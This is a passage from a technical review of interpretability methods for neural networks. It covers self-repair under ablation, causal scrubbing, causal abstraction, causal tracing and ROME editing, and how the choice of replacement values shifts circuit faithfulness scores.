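Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons in the last MLP that normally oppose the ablated head and oppose it less once it is removed. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons that helped most changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

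They also found that GPT-2 small's "backup" heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. To explain this, they suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one to do it outputs a signal to the others that the task is done. The backups also copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which supports this idea. The idea doesn't cover every head, since heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences don't seem to have replacements.

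### Ablation as a dose

These studies mostly compared an intact model with an ablated one. Two points aren't enough to tell whether a component switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to its input. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured several points between and beyond these two, and argue that self-repair is a proportional response.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. The score was the logit margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. The experiments identified a "core" of one or two neurons in each model. Replacing the core's activations with those from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the score.

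Suppose a core neuron has activation a on the current statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, and doses below −1 exaggerate the wrong signal.

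Zero ablation can produce almost any dose on this scale. If a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m = 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2 on the true statement and 2(2 − 0)/(3 − 1) = +2 on the false one. For both statements, later components then receive a value further toward false than the false statement normally produces, so the ablation does not simply remove the signal.

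Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs whose activations barely differ. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from similar statements gives a dose near +1 when the donor has the same truth value and near −1 when it doesn't, so it either changes little or swaps the signal completely. This variation could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, although Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat those experiments at controlled doses.

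To measure how a later component responds, they nested one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose while the model reads the statement.
2. Set the core to the same dose, measured from the other side, while the model reads the partner statement, and record the later component's activation.
3. Paste that activation into the first run and measure how far the margin falls.

The fall is the component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer at that dose and negative if it opposes it. Both runs compared in step 3 have the same altered core, so the damage to the core itself cancels out. For doses between −1 and +1, Ahmad and colleagues propose that

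E(λ) = own + slope × λ

The slope measures how much of the core's signal reaches the answer through this component. The component is called a relay if the slope is positive and a counterweight if it is negative. "Own" is what the component contributes by other routes, with separate values for true and false statements. A backup that switched on at some level of damage would give a flat line followed by a rise.

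### One neuron from opposing to supporting

Gemma's neuron L38.n7088 pushes the output towards the word "wrong". Its fitted slope is −0.727, and its own contribution is −0.332 on true statements and −0.103 on false ones. The fitted line therefore predicts −0.332 − 0.727 = −1.06 on true statements in the intact model. The table compares the neuron's measured contributions with the line's predictions.

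| Dose | True: measured | True: line | False: measured | False: line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1.42 | −1.06 | −0.72 | −0.83 |
| −1 (core swapped) | +0.47 | +0.40 | +0.61 | +0.62 |
| −3 | +1.06 | +1.85 | +2.20 | +2.08 |
| −7 | +1.22 | +4.76 | +2.73 | +4.99 |

The neuron pushes against the right answer in the intact model and towards it once the core carries the opposite signal. The simplest explanation is that the neuron writes "wrong" more strongly the more the core favours "True", so it counteracts the core's answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

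On the fitted lines, the neuron switches from opposing the right answer to supporting it at a dose of −0.46 for true statements and −0.14 for false ones. At a dose of 0, where the core's signal is missing, the neuron still slightly opposes the right answer. Losing the signal therefore only weakens the opposition, and the neuron starts to help when the core pushes toward the wrong answer. Calling the neuron a backup would be misleading, because a backup should help when the core's signal is missing.

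The response flattens at doses beyond −1, where the line greatly overestimates it. Ahmad and colleagues' most striking result for this neuron is a rise from −2.1 to +3.9, with both kinds of statement added together, but reaching +3.9 takes a dose of −7. Within the range where they defend the law, the rise is from −2.1 to +1.1.

### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to 81 neurons and other directions that come after the core. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The only requirement was a slope reliably different from zero, so the line does not fit all 68 well.

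Better evidence for the shape of the response comes from doses held out of the fit. Each line was fitted at +1, 0 and −1, then tested on model runs at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a curve fitted through the same three doses gave a sixth. The responses are smooth and roughly linear, which counts against a sudden switch but doesn't establish that a straight line is the correct description.

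The weights also suggest that the coupling existed before any intervention. Without running the model, Ahmad and colleagues compared what the core writes to the residual stream with what each direction reads from it. The degree of match predicted the ranking of slope sizes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay, and it predicts the ranking of the directions' effects in the intact model about as well as the ranking of their slopes.

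A component with a negative slope can contribute almost nothing in the intact model, rather than oppose the answer. A Mistral neuron, L24.n4907, has an own contribution of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. On its fitted line it contributes 0.095 − 0.093 = 0.002 when the model is intact and 0.095 + 0.093 = 0.188 when the core is swapped. Ablating it alone would give the same near-zero result as ablating a dormant backup, but here the result is near zero because the neuron's own contribution and the influence of the core nearly cancel.

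The choice of directions limits the claim further. Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so their list could be missing backups whose weights don't do this. They acknowledge that some components may have almost no coupling in the intact model and activate only after an ablation. All 81 directions also come from one true-or-false task.

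They nevertheless argue for a single explanation of self-repair, which goes too far. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions they checked, but swapping the core's value doesn't shrink the residual stream as deleting it does. They accept that rescaling occurs after deletions, so at least some of the recovery that Rushing and Nanda measured needs a separate explanation.

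### The same test on the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the Mary-and-John task, with two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Ten of the heads they studied are in layers 10 and 11, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven had a reliable slope and a roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, as its role in suppressing copies would suggest, and the next steepest was −0.127.

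The slopes for the heads labelled as backups agree with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' pairwise ablations. L11H2 and L10H2, which changed most in those ablations, have slopes of −0.127 and −0.084, while L10H1 and L10H10, which hardly changed, have slopes of −0.004 and −0.018. The slope for L10H1 is indistinguishable from zero, so that head seems neither to be recruited as a backup nor to oppose this core.

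L11H10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. The response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7, through which L11H10 receives much of the core's signal. The count of seven is somewhat fragile. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the reachable heads no longer pass, and one earlier head passes even though the core can't affect it.

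### What a component does, could do and was trained to do

If the counterweight account is right for a component, the component followed the same rule before and after the ablation, and only its input changed. This does not settle the component's function, because ablating the core alone does not show what the compensating component does in the intact model, what it would do after damage, or whether training selected it for either.

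In the intact model, L10H7 reduces confidence in words copied from earlier in the text. Removing its direct effect takes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Its contribution to self-repair is a side effect of having less to suppress, so on Cummins's account compensation is not its function.

The backup name movers are harder to classify. On the Mary-and-John sentences, some of them contribute little until the name movers are ablated. The same heads also copy names in ordinary text, so copying can still be part of what they do in the intact model. "Backup" describes their relation to the name movers on one kind of sentence. Researchers would need to test a head on a much wider range of text before concluding that its only function is to compensate.

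These experiments do not show that training selected for repair. McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a network would use parameters to compensate for an ablation that never happens in normal use. They speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails, but they did not test this. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair may instead be a by-product of other mechanisms.

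McDougall and colleagues distinguish why a head formed from how it now mainly improves predictions. L10H7 may have formed to curb overconfidence, to counter crude copying by earlier heads, or to correct GPT-2's tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using the same matrix to read and write tokens. They suggest examining checkpoints from training to see whether suppressing heads appear at the same time as copying heads. Ahmad and colleagues compared each of their four models with its version before instruction tuning and found the same kind of response in the counterweights they examined. The coupling therefore dates from pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show why it arose.

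## Causal scrubbing of a bracket-matching network

The earlier measures show how much a behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component computes. In causal scrubbing, a researcher makes a claim about what each part of a network computes, then replaces every internal value that, if the claim is true, can change without affecting the behaviour. If performance falls, the claim is wrong or incomplete. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed the procedure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because researchers had no systematic way to check their interpretations (*Causal Scrubbing*, 2022).

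### How the procedure works

The hypothesis is a small graph. Each node is a quantity the network supposedly computes, such as whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Arrows show which quantities depend on which, and a mapping links each node to a part of the network. If a part computes only whether the number is greater than 3, then 5 and 8 are equivalent for that part, and replacing its output on a 5 with its output on an 8 should leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

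One run of the test has five steps:

1. Draw a reference input and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. Start at the network's output. For each part that feeds into it under the hypothesis, draw a random input on which that part's quantity has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Move back to the parts that feed into those parts and repeat, matching each quantity to its value on the input just drawn.
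4. For everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, draw an input completely at random.
5. Run the network with all these replacements in place and score its output against the reference answer.

A head can influence the output by several routes, and its role in the hypothesis may differ between them. The procedure therefore rewrites the network as a tree in which every route has its own copy of the head and its own input. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, which makes some tests slow. The simplest case is resampling a single component, where the hypothesis is that the component doesn't matter.

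The researcher averages the loss, a measure of error, over many runs and calculates

share of performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when its answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. *Causal Scrubbing* cautions in its appendix that the result is not a true fraction, because it can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

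### Two bits that are always equal

A small example shows how this differs from zero ablation. Components A and B each carry one bit, and the two bits are always equal. Both are 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half. The network outputs A OR B. A researcher suspects that B does not affect the output.

| Actual bits | Right output | B set to 0 | B resampled as 0 | B resampled as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
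| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting B to zero never changes the output, which suggests that the network doesn't use B. Replacing B with its value on a random input gives four equally likely cases, and the output is wrong in one of them. The claim that the output depends only on A therefore fails the causal scrubbing test.

The wrong answer comes from a state that no actual input produces (A = 0 and B = 1). It shows that the network responds to B, but B never changes an answer in normal use.

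The appendix gives a similar example with a backup module. A model normally uses modules M1 and M2, and M3 takes over if M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 therefore brings in M3, so M2 looks unimportant. Resampling M2 gives the model a misleading signal instead of zero, and performance falls.

Now suppose the hypothesis is that both bits matter and the network combines them. B's value may then come only from inputs with the same bit, so no replacement changes anything and the score is 100%. But the hypothesis that the network computes A AND B also scores 100%. AND and OR agree whenever the bits are equal, so these replacements can't distinguish them.

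### What the bracket network checks

Redwood's main test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like ")(". The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it correctly classified 99.99% of the randomly generated strings in the study.

Earlier work had suggested that the network reads from right to left. At each position, it calculates what share of the brackets from there to the end are opening brackets. A string is balanced if this share is exactly one half for the whole string and never more than one half at any position. The string ")(" meets the first condition but fails the second, because the share at its last position is 1.

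In the hypothesis, L0H0 calculates the shares, L1H0 and L2H0 output the result of the first test, and L2H1 outputs the result of the second. An initial version of the hypothesis, which specified only which late heads output which test result, recovered 88% of performance. But L2H0 was also rejecting strings that begin with ")", even those with equal numbers of each bracket. Adding a check that the first bracket is an opening one raised the score to 93%. The two versions of the test agree on most strings, so the researchers could easily have missed this error if they had looked only at the 88% score.

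They then added claims about how the heads get their information:

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Which late heads report which test | 93% |
| The same, plus how L1H0 and L2H0 use L0H0's output | 88% |
| The same as the first, plus how L2H1 checks each position | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

The score falls because each added claim allows more replacements. The claim about L2H1 is especially demanding because the head's input at each position can come from a different string, and a sign of failure at just one position can make the head reject the whole string. This version first scored 77%. The score rose to 84% when the researchers took into account that L0H0 also attends somewhat to brackets before the current position.

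Chan and colleagues conclude that the account is reasonably accurate but wrong in some details. The percentages make it look better than it is. The shuffled loss is very high, at 4.30, because the network's predictions are confident even when shuffling makes them wrong. A rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true proportion, would have a loss of 0.573, which is about 87% on this scale, well above the 72% for the full account.

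The researchers expect that adjusting the scrubbed network's confidence would make it much better than the constant rule of always answering "unbalanced". Its accuracy gives this some support, since it is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the constant rule. But the account of how L1H0 and L2H0 use L0H0 scored 88%, and replacing L0H0's output along those routes with its output on a random string still scored 84%. The specific claim about L0H0 therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 88 points.

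### Refining the account of induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Dursley" has already appeared in a text and "Durs" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed "Durs" before and predicts "ley". In the standard account, an early head first copies information about each token to the next position, and the induction head then attends to the position where that information matches the current token.

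*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account in a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Under the hypothesis, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on what the early head copied. A score of 0% here means the scrubbed model does no better than one whose induction heads' outputs come from unrelated text, so the scores aren't comparable with those for the bracket network.

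| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run unchanged for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

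In the standard account, the three separate shortfalls add up to 80 percentage points, but the joint shortfall is 65. Testing the claims one at a time therefore doesn't show how well they work together, just as the effects of single ablations don't determine the effect of a joint ablation.

The separate scores helped the researchers find what the hypothesis was missing. The query had the lowest score, which improved when the hypothesis let the head match several tokens instead of one. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Running these heads unchanged gave the highest score, 91%, but left their role unexplained. The last version scored 86% but explained more. All copies of a token have the same initial representation, so attending to several of them has much the same effect as attending to the current one.

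It is unclear how high a score has to be. In later comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, admitted not knowing whether explanations with scores such as 20% or 50% were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. Shlegeris also wrote that the poor results led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later, and recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task. This test would avoid the need to interpret the percentage, but an explanation could help with one task and still be wrong about the mechanism.

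### False accounts that pass

A low score is good evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score is weaker evidence for one, because a false hypothesis can make true predictions. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such cases in artificial networks whose workings they knew. Causal scrubbing did well on a network that adds four digits in a particular order. When they tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, the error was zero for the correct order and grew with the number of additions a hypothesis got wrong.

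It did badly on a network that made mistakes of its own. This network adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or 1, then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last entry. Scrubbing therefore replaces that entry with a random one. Half the time the entry stays the same and so does the error. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which reduces the error to 0, and a quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, which increases it to 4. The average is

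½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

This equals the original error, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance.

Looking at inputs separately exposes the problem. The scrubbed network's average error is 1 for lists ending in 1 and 3 for lists ending in −1, while the original network's error is 2 for both. Redwood's researchers told Scheurer and colleagues that Redwood had begun checking losses on individual inputs. Another remedy is to compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's outputs rather than with the correct answers.

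The appendix defends using the average score by arguing that comparing outputs would force an explanation to account for random noise. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replied that a mechanism with no net effect on these inputs might matter a great deal on others. The average is enough to explain why a network scores well on a particular dataset, but an auditor who wants to know what else the network might do needs to see the differences in output that the average hides.

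A hypothesis can match a network's outputs exactly and still leave out parts of the mechanism. Suppose two components each write sin(x) and a third writes −sin(x), so the total is sin(x). A hypothesis that names only the first component can reproduce every output, because scrubbing normally draws the irrelevant inputs to a node from the same random example, and the other two still cancel. Chan and colleagues describe a related problem with the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can make the remaining ones seem to explain all the performance.

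A hypothesis can also introduce the right answer from outside the model. In an example from the appendix, a model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot work out. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses and averages 0.5. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. Its average across both modes is 0.25.

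The false hypothesis is that the model gives the right answer in hard mode. In scrubbing, half of the permitted replacements for a hard question are other hard questions, on which the model outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy questions on which its guess happens to match the right bit for the hard question. The average score in hard mode therefore rises to 5. In easy mode it falls to 0.25, because half of the guesses become "I don't know". The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the model's real score.

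The bracket study also had an unearned improvement, though a milder one. The researchers split L2H1's input at each position into several terms and took the terms from different strings. This more specific hypothesis should have scored lower, but in one such test the score rose from 77% to 81%. Mixing the terms had diluted signs of imbalance that would otherwise have made the head reject balanced strings.

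As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the bracket example, the adversary could require all the terms to come from the same string. This would also catch the hidden −sin(x). The proposal is incomplete because nobody at Redwood knew how to combine two hypotheses that divide the same network into incompatible graphs.

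Researchers also learn little from a high score about what happens inside a single node. If one node stands for "sorts the list", the hypothesis passes the test whether the network uses quicksort, mergesort or another method. A commenter pointed out that the test can distinguish these methods if the hypothesis breaks the method into steps. Scheurer and colleagues agree, but say researchers can easily forget the distinction when one method seems obvious.

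### Replacements that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged. Causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simple algorithm, also tests predictions about how the output should change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's main experiment, the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input, replaces one component's value with its value from a "source" input, and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

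The example network takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the second pair is triangle, triangle. Swapping in the source's result for the second pair should change the answer to "true".

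Four neurons in the network's first hidden layer correspond to that result. Swapping their activations did change the answer to "true". Geiger and colleagues had built this network by hand to follow the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's on every permitted swap.

This test can distinguish the two hypotheses that scrubbing could not tell apart in the two-bit example. When the base input has both bits 0 and the source input has both bits 1, swapping only B makes the network output 0 OR 1 = 1. The AND hypothesis predicts 0 AND 1 = 0, so the test rejects that hypothesis.

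Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a very simple causal abstraction, in which the algorithm has an input, an output and a switch for whether the ablation has taken place. Removing information about a concept can show that the network uses the concept, but such an algorithm has nothing to represent how. They group causal scrubbing with ablation because scrubbing intervenes only on the network, never on the hypothesis.

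*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that neither method is always stricter. Causal scrubbing accepts the useless hypothesis that every part of the network retains the whole input, because that hypothesis permits no replacements. Interchange interventions can reject it. But scrubbing can feed different inputs to the same component along different routes, so it detects some errors that ordinary interchange interventions miss. Both methods compare only final outputs, so a hypothesis can pass even if it includes mechanisms the network doesn't have, as long as they don't affect the output.

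*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* presents a harder case. A model has two inputs that are always equal, and its output depends only on the first. A simplified model with one input variable passes the causal abstraction test even if that variable stands for the second input, because the definition used in the puzzle intervenes only on intermediate values and never makes the two inputs differ. That simplified model identifies the wrong cause, and it would make wrong predictions if the inputs ever differed.

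One reply is that an explanation should include the conditions under which it holds, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The puzzle's author accepts that this would make the predictions correct but denies that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. That seems right if the aim is to identify which input the model uses. A researcher can use the condition to judge when the explanation is safe to use, but the explanation is still wrong about the input.

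Causal scrubbing would reject the wrong account if the two inputs reached the output by separate routes. It would resample the first input, which that account treats as irrelevant, and with two equally likely values this would change the output half the time. But it couldn't distinguish between two perfectly correlated features as the one a single component detects. If every sentence in a dataset that mentions Paris also mentions France, and vice versa, the labels "Paris detector" and "France detector" would permit the same replacements.

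### Many explanations for one network

Each of these examples contains one or two false explanations that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count every passing explanation in networks small enough to search completely. They trained the networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

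Méloux and colleagues tried two approaches to interpreting an XOR network. The first was to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or roughly 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out, which produced 159 mappings that passed perfectly. The numbers grew with the size of the network and fell when it was trained on more tasks.

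The counts show that more than one explanation can get a perfect score, even on interchange interventions. Two researchers could assign different functions to the same neuron and both pass. The counts don't show how much the explanations differ, though. In such a small network, many of the circuits must share neurons, and some of the differences may not matter to a researcher.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. If understanding does require a unique explanation, researchers may need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation.

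The pragmatic answer works best when the network will face inputs like those in the test. Scheurer and colleagues warn that mechanisms that behave identically on a test set can behave very differently elsewhere, so an explanation is only as reassuring as the most harmful mechanism that fits it. An auditor would therefore need to know whether any surviving explanation predicts harmful behaviour on untested inputs, even with no way to choose between the rest.

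*ScrubID* proposes a more routine response for transformers. It runs diagnostic checks on candidate circuits, records any failures in a certificate, and highlights the simplest circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Its numerical results use only activation patching, although the design also allows for causal scrubbing. Choosing the simplest circuit is a consistent rule, but a trained network need not use the simplest mechanism that fits the tests.

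## Factual recall and the choice of replacement value

GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is a larger relative of GPT-2 small, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Some part of the network must connect the tower with the city. Researchers have looked for that part by corrupting the model's representation of the subject and then restoring one part of the network at a time. The location they find depends partly on how they corrupt the representation.

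### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every internal state.
2. Run it again with random noise on the initial representations of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so that the model is much less likely to say "Seattle".
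3. Repeat the noisy run, but paste in the saved state at one layer and one token, and let the model continue from there.

A state's score is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus the probability in the second. This method is denoising, with noise as the replacement value.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a late state at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the loss, as expected so close to the output. The recovery also peaked earlier, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention in later layers copies them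 to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by editing facts with a method called ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP's output weights so that the activations for "Space Needle" produce a vector that leads to "Paris". On a standard test set, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Since the edits were in the layers that tracing had identified, their success seemed to confirm the tracing results.

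### Where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's tracing score with how well ROME could overwrite the fact at that layer, for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing scores raised that to 94.8%.

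This result is less stark than it looks, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried editing methods whose results varied more, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the goal was to force the right answer from a noisy subject, which is the editing task most like tracing.

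The two experiments measure different things. A high tracing score means that a state carries enough information to restore the answer. That state is the running sum of everything earlier layers have written at that token, so the score can show where the information passes without showing which layer supplied it. A successful edit shows where new information can override the old. Suppose layers 15 to 20 together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 5 to the logit of "Paris" could change the model's answer to "Paris" even if layer 6 had no part in the original answer.

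Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit to a layer is evidence that the layer could store the fact, but not a good test of whether it does in the unedited model.

### Deletion and spoofing

The noise in causal tracing is an awkward replacement value. It is added to the subject's true representation, so some information remains, and the result may not resemble any real subject.

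Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of what the component normally conveys, while spoofing is the harm done by what the replacement conveys instead. Overwriting an output for the Space Needle with one for the Eiffel Tower deletes evidence for "Seattle" and adds evidence for "Paris". The new value may also conflict with information from other components and put later layers in a state that did not occur in training.

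Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a fixed replacement allows. It sets the component to

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, intact model)

where L measures how far apart the two models' predictions are and the average is over the prompts under study. The component's importance is the average loss at a*. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

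No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. Replacing the output with a random value amounts to trying many constants, and their average loss can't be lower than that of the best one.

An invented example shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. A component writes −2 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half. Later layers square this value, so the intact model outputs 4 or 16. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated model's output and the intact model's output.

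| Replacement | Value written | Output | Loss when the output should be 4 | Loss when it should be 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 16 | 256 | 136 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 9 | 225 | 117 |
| Resampled | −2 or 4 | 4 or 16 | 0 or 144 | 144 or 0 | 72 |
| Optimal | 3.16 | 10 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The lowest loss the model can achieve without information about the kind of prompt is 36. Zero ablation adds another 100 points through spoofing, because later layers turn the zero into an output far from the correct one for most prompts.

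Li and Janson found gaps of this size in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of its loss under resampling and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the loss recorded with the usual methods. Of the four methods, optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to the one obtained by replacing their values with those from a matching sentence with different names. Its rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

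Replacing a component's output with a fitted constant misses any component that does the same thing on every prompt, because the constant can reproduce that output exactly. A contrast between two closely matched prompts misses these components too. The best constants also depend on which other components are missing. If researchers refit them for every subset, the scores v(S) use different replacement values, and an interaction or Shapley value calculated from those scores partly reflects the change of constants.

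### The same facts with a different replacement

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, overwriting the subject's tokens with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. The right answer had a probability of 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then measured what share of the lost probability each restoration recovered.

At the last token of the prompt, the best window of five attention layers (30 to 34) recovered 42.6% with the constant, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. At the subject's tokens, nine-layer windows of attention had slightly positive scores from layer 0 to layer 30 with noise, but with the constant the effect was concentrated in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. The choice of replacement value therefore affects whether a fact appears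 to be spread thinly over most of the network or concentrated in a few places.

The higher peaks are partly a result of the fitting, because Li and Janson chose the constant separately for each component so that restoring it would work as well as possible. The near-zero scores in the middle layers are more persuasive, since they stayed low even though the fitting favored higher scores. On factual recall, Li and Janson compared the constant only with noise, so this experiment doesn't show how well zero, mean or resample ablation would have done.

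### How far a circuit's score can move

Replacement values matter just as much when researchers score a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the Mary-and-John task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with small changes to the procedure. Some versions gave more than 100%, meaning the circuit's logit difference was larger than the full model's. Others gave less than 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

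Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token gave lower scores than ablating only where the circuit's description allowed. Ablating connections between heads gave higher scores than ablating the heads' whole outputs. Ablating connections best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, but its median score was well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Computing the percentages first gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. On real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. The circuit therefore does not match the model on many sentences, despite the 87% average.

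Miller and colleagues also show that the "true" circuit can depend on the replacement value. They use a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces the position with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position, and the program fails. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms with resampling, but had scored them against an answer key that assumed zero ablation, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used a key based on resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to ablate connections, as the third already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

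Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of what defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only asks how the model picks the right name. This advice is sensible, but two faithfulness scores are then comparable only if they come from the same procedure, and no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used the same procedure.

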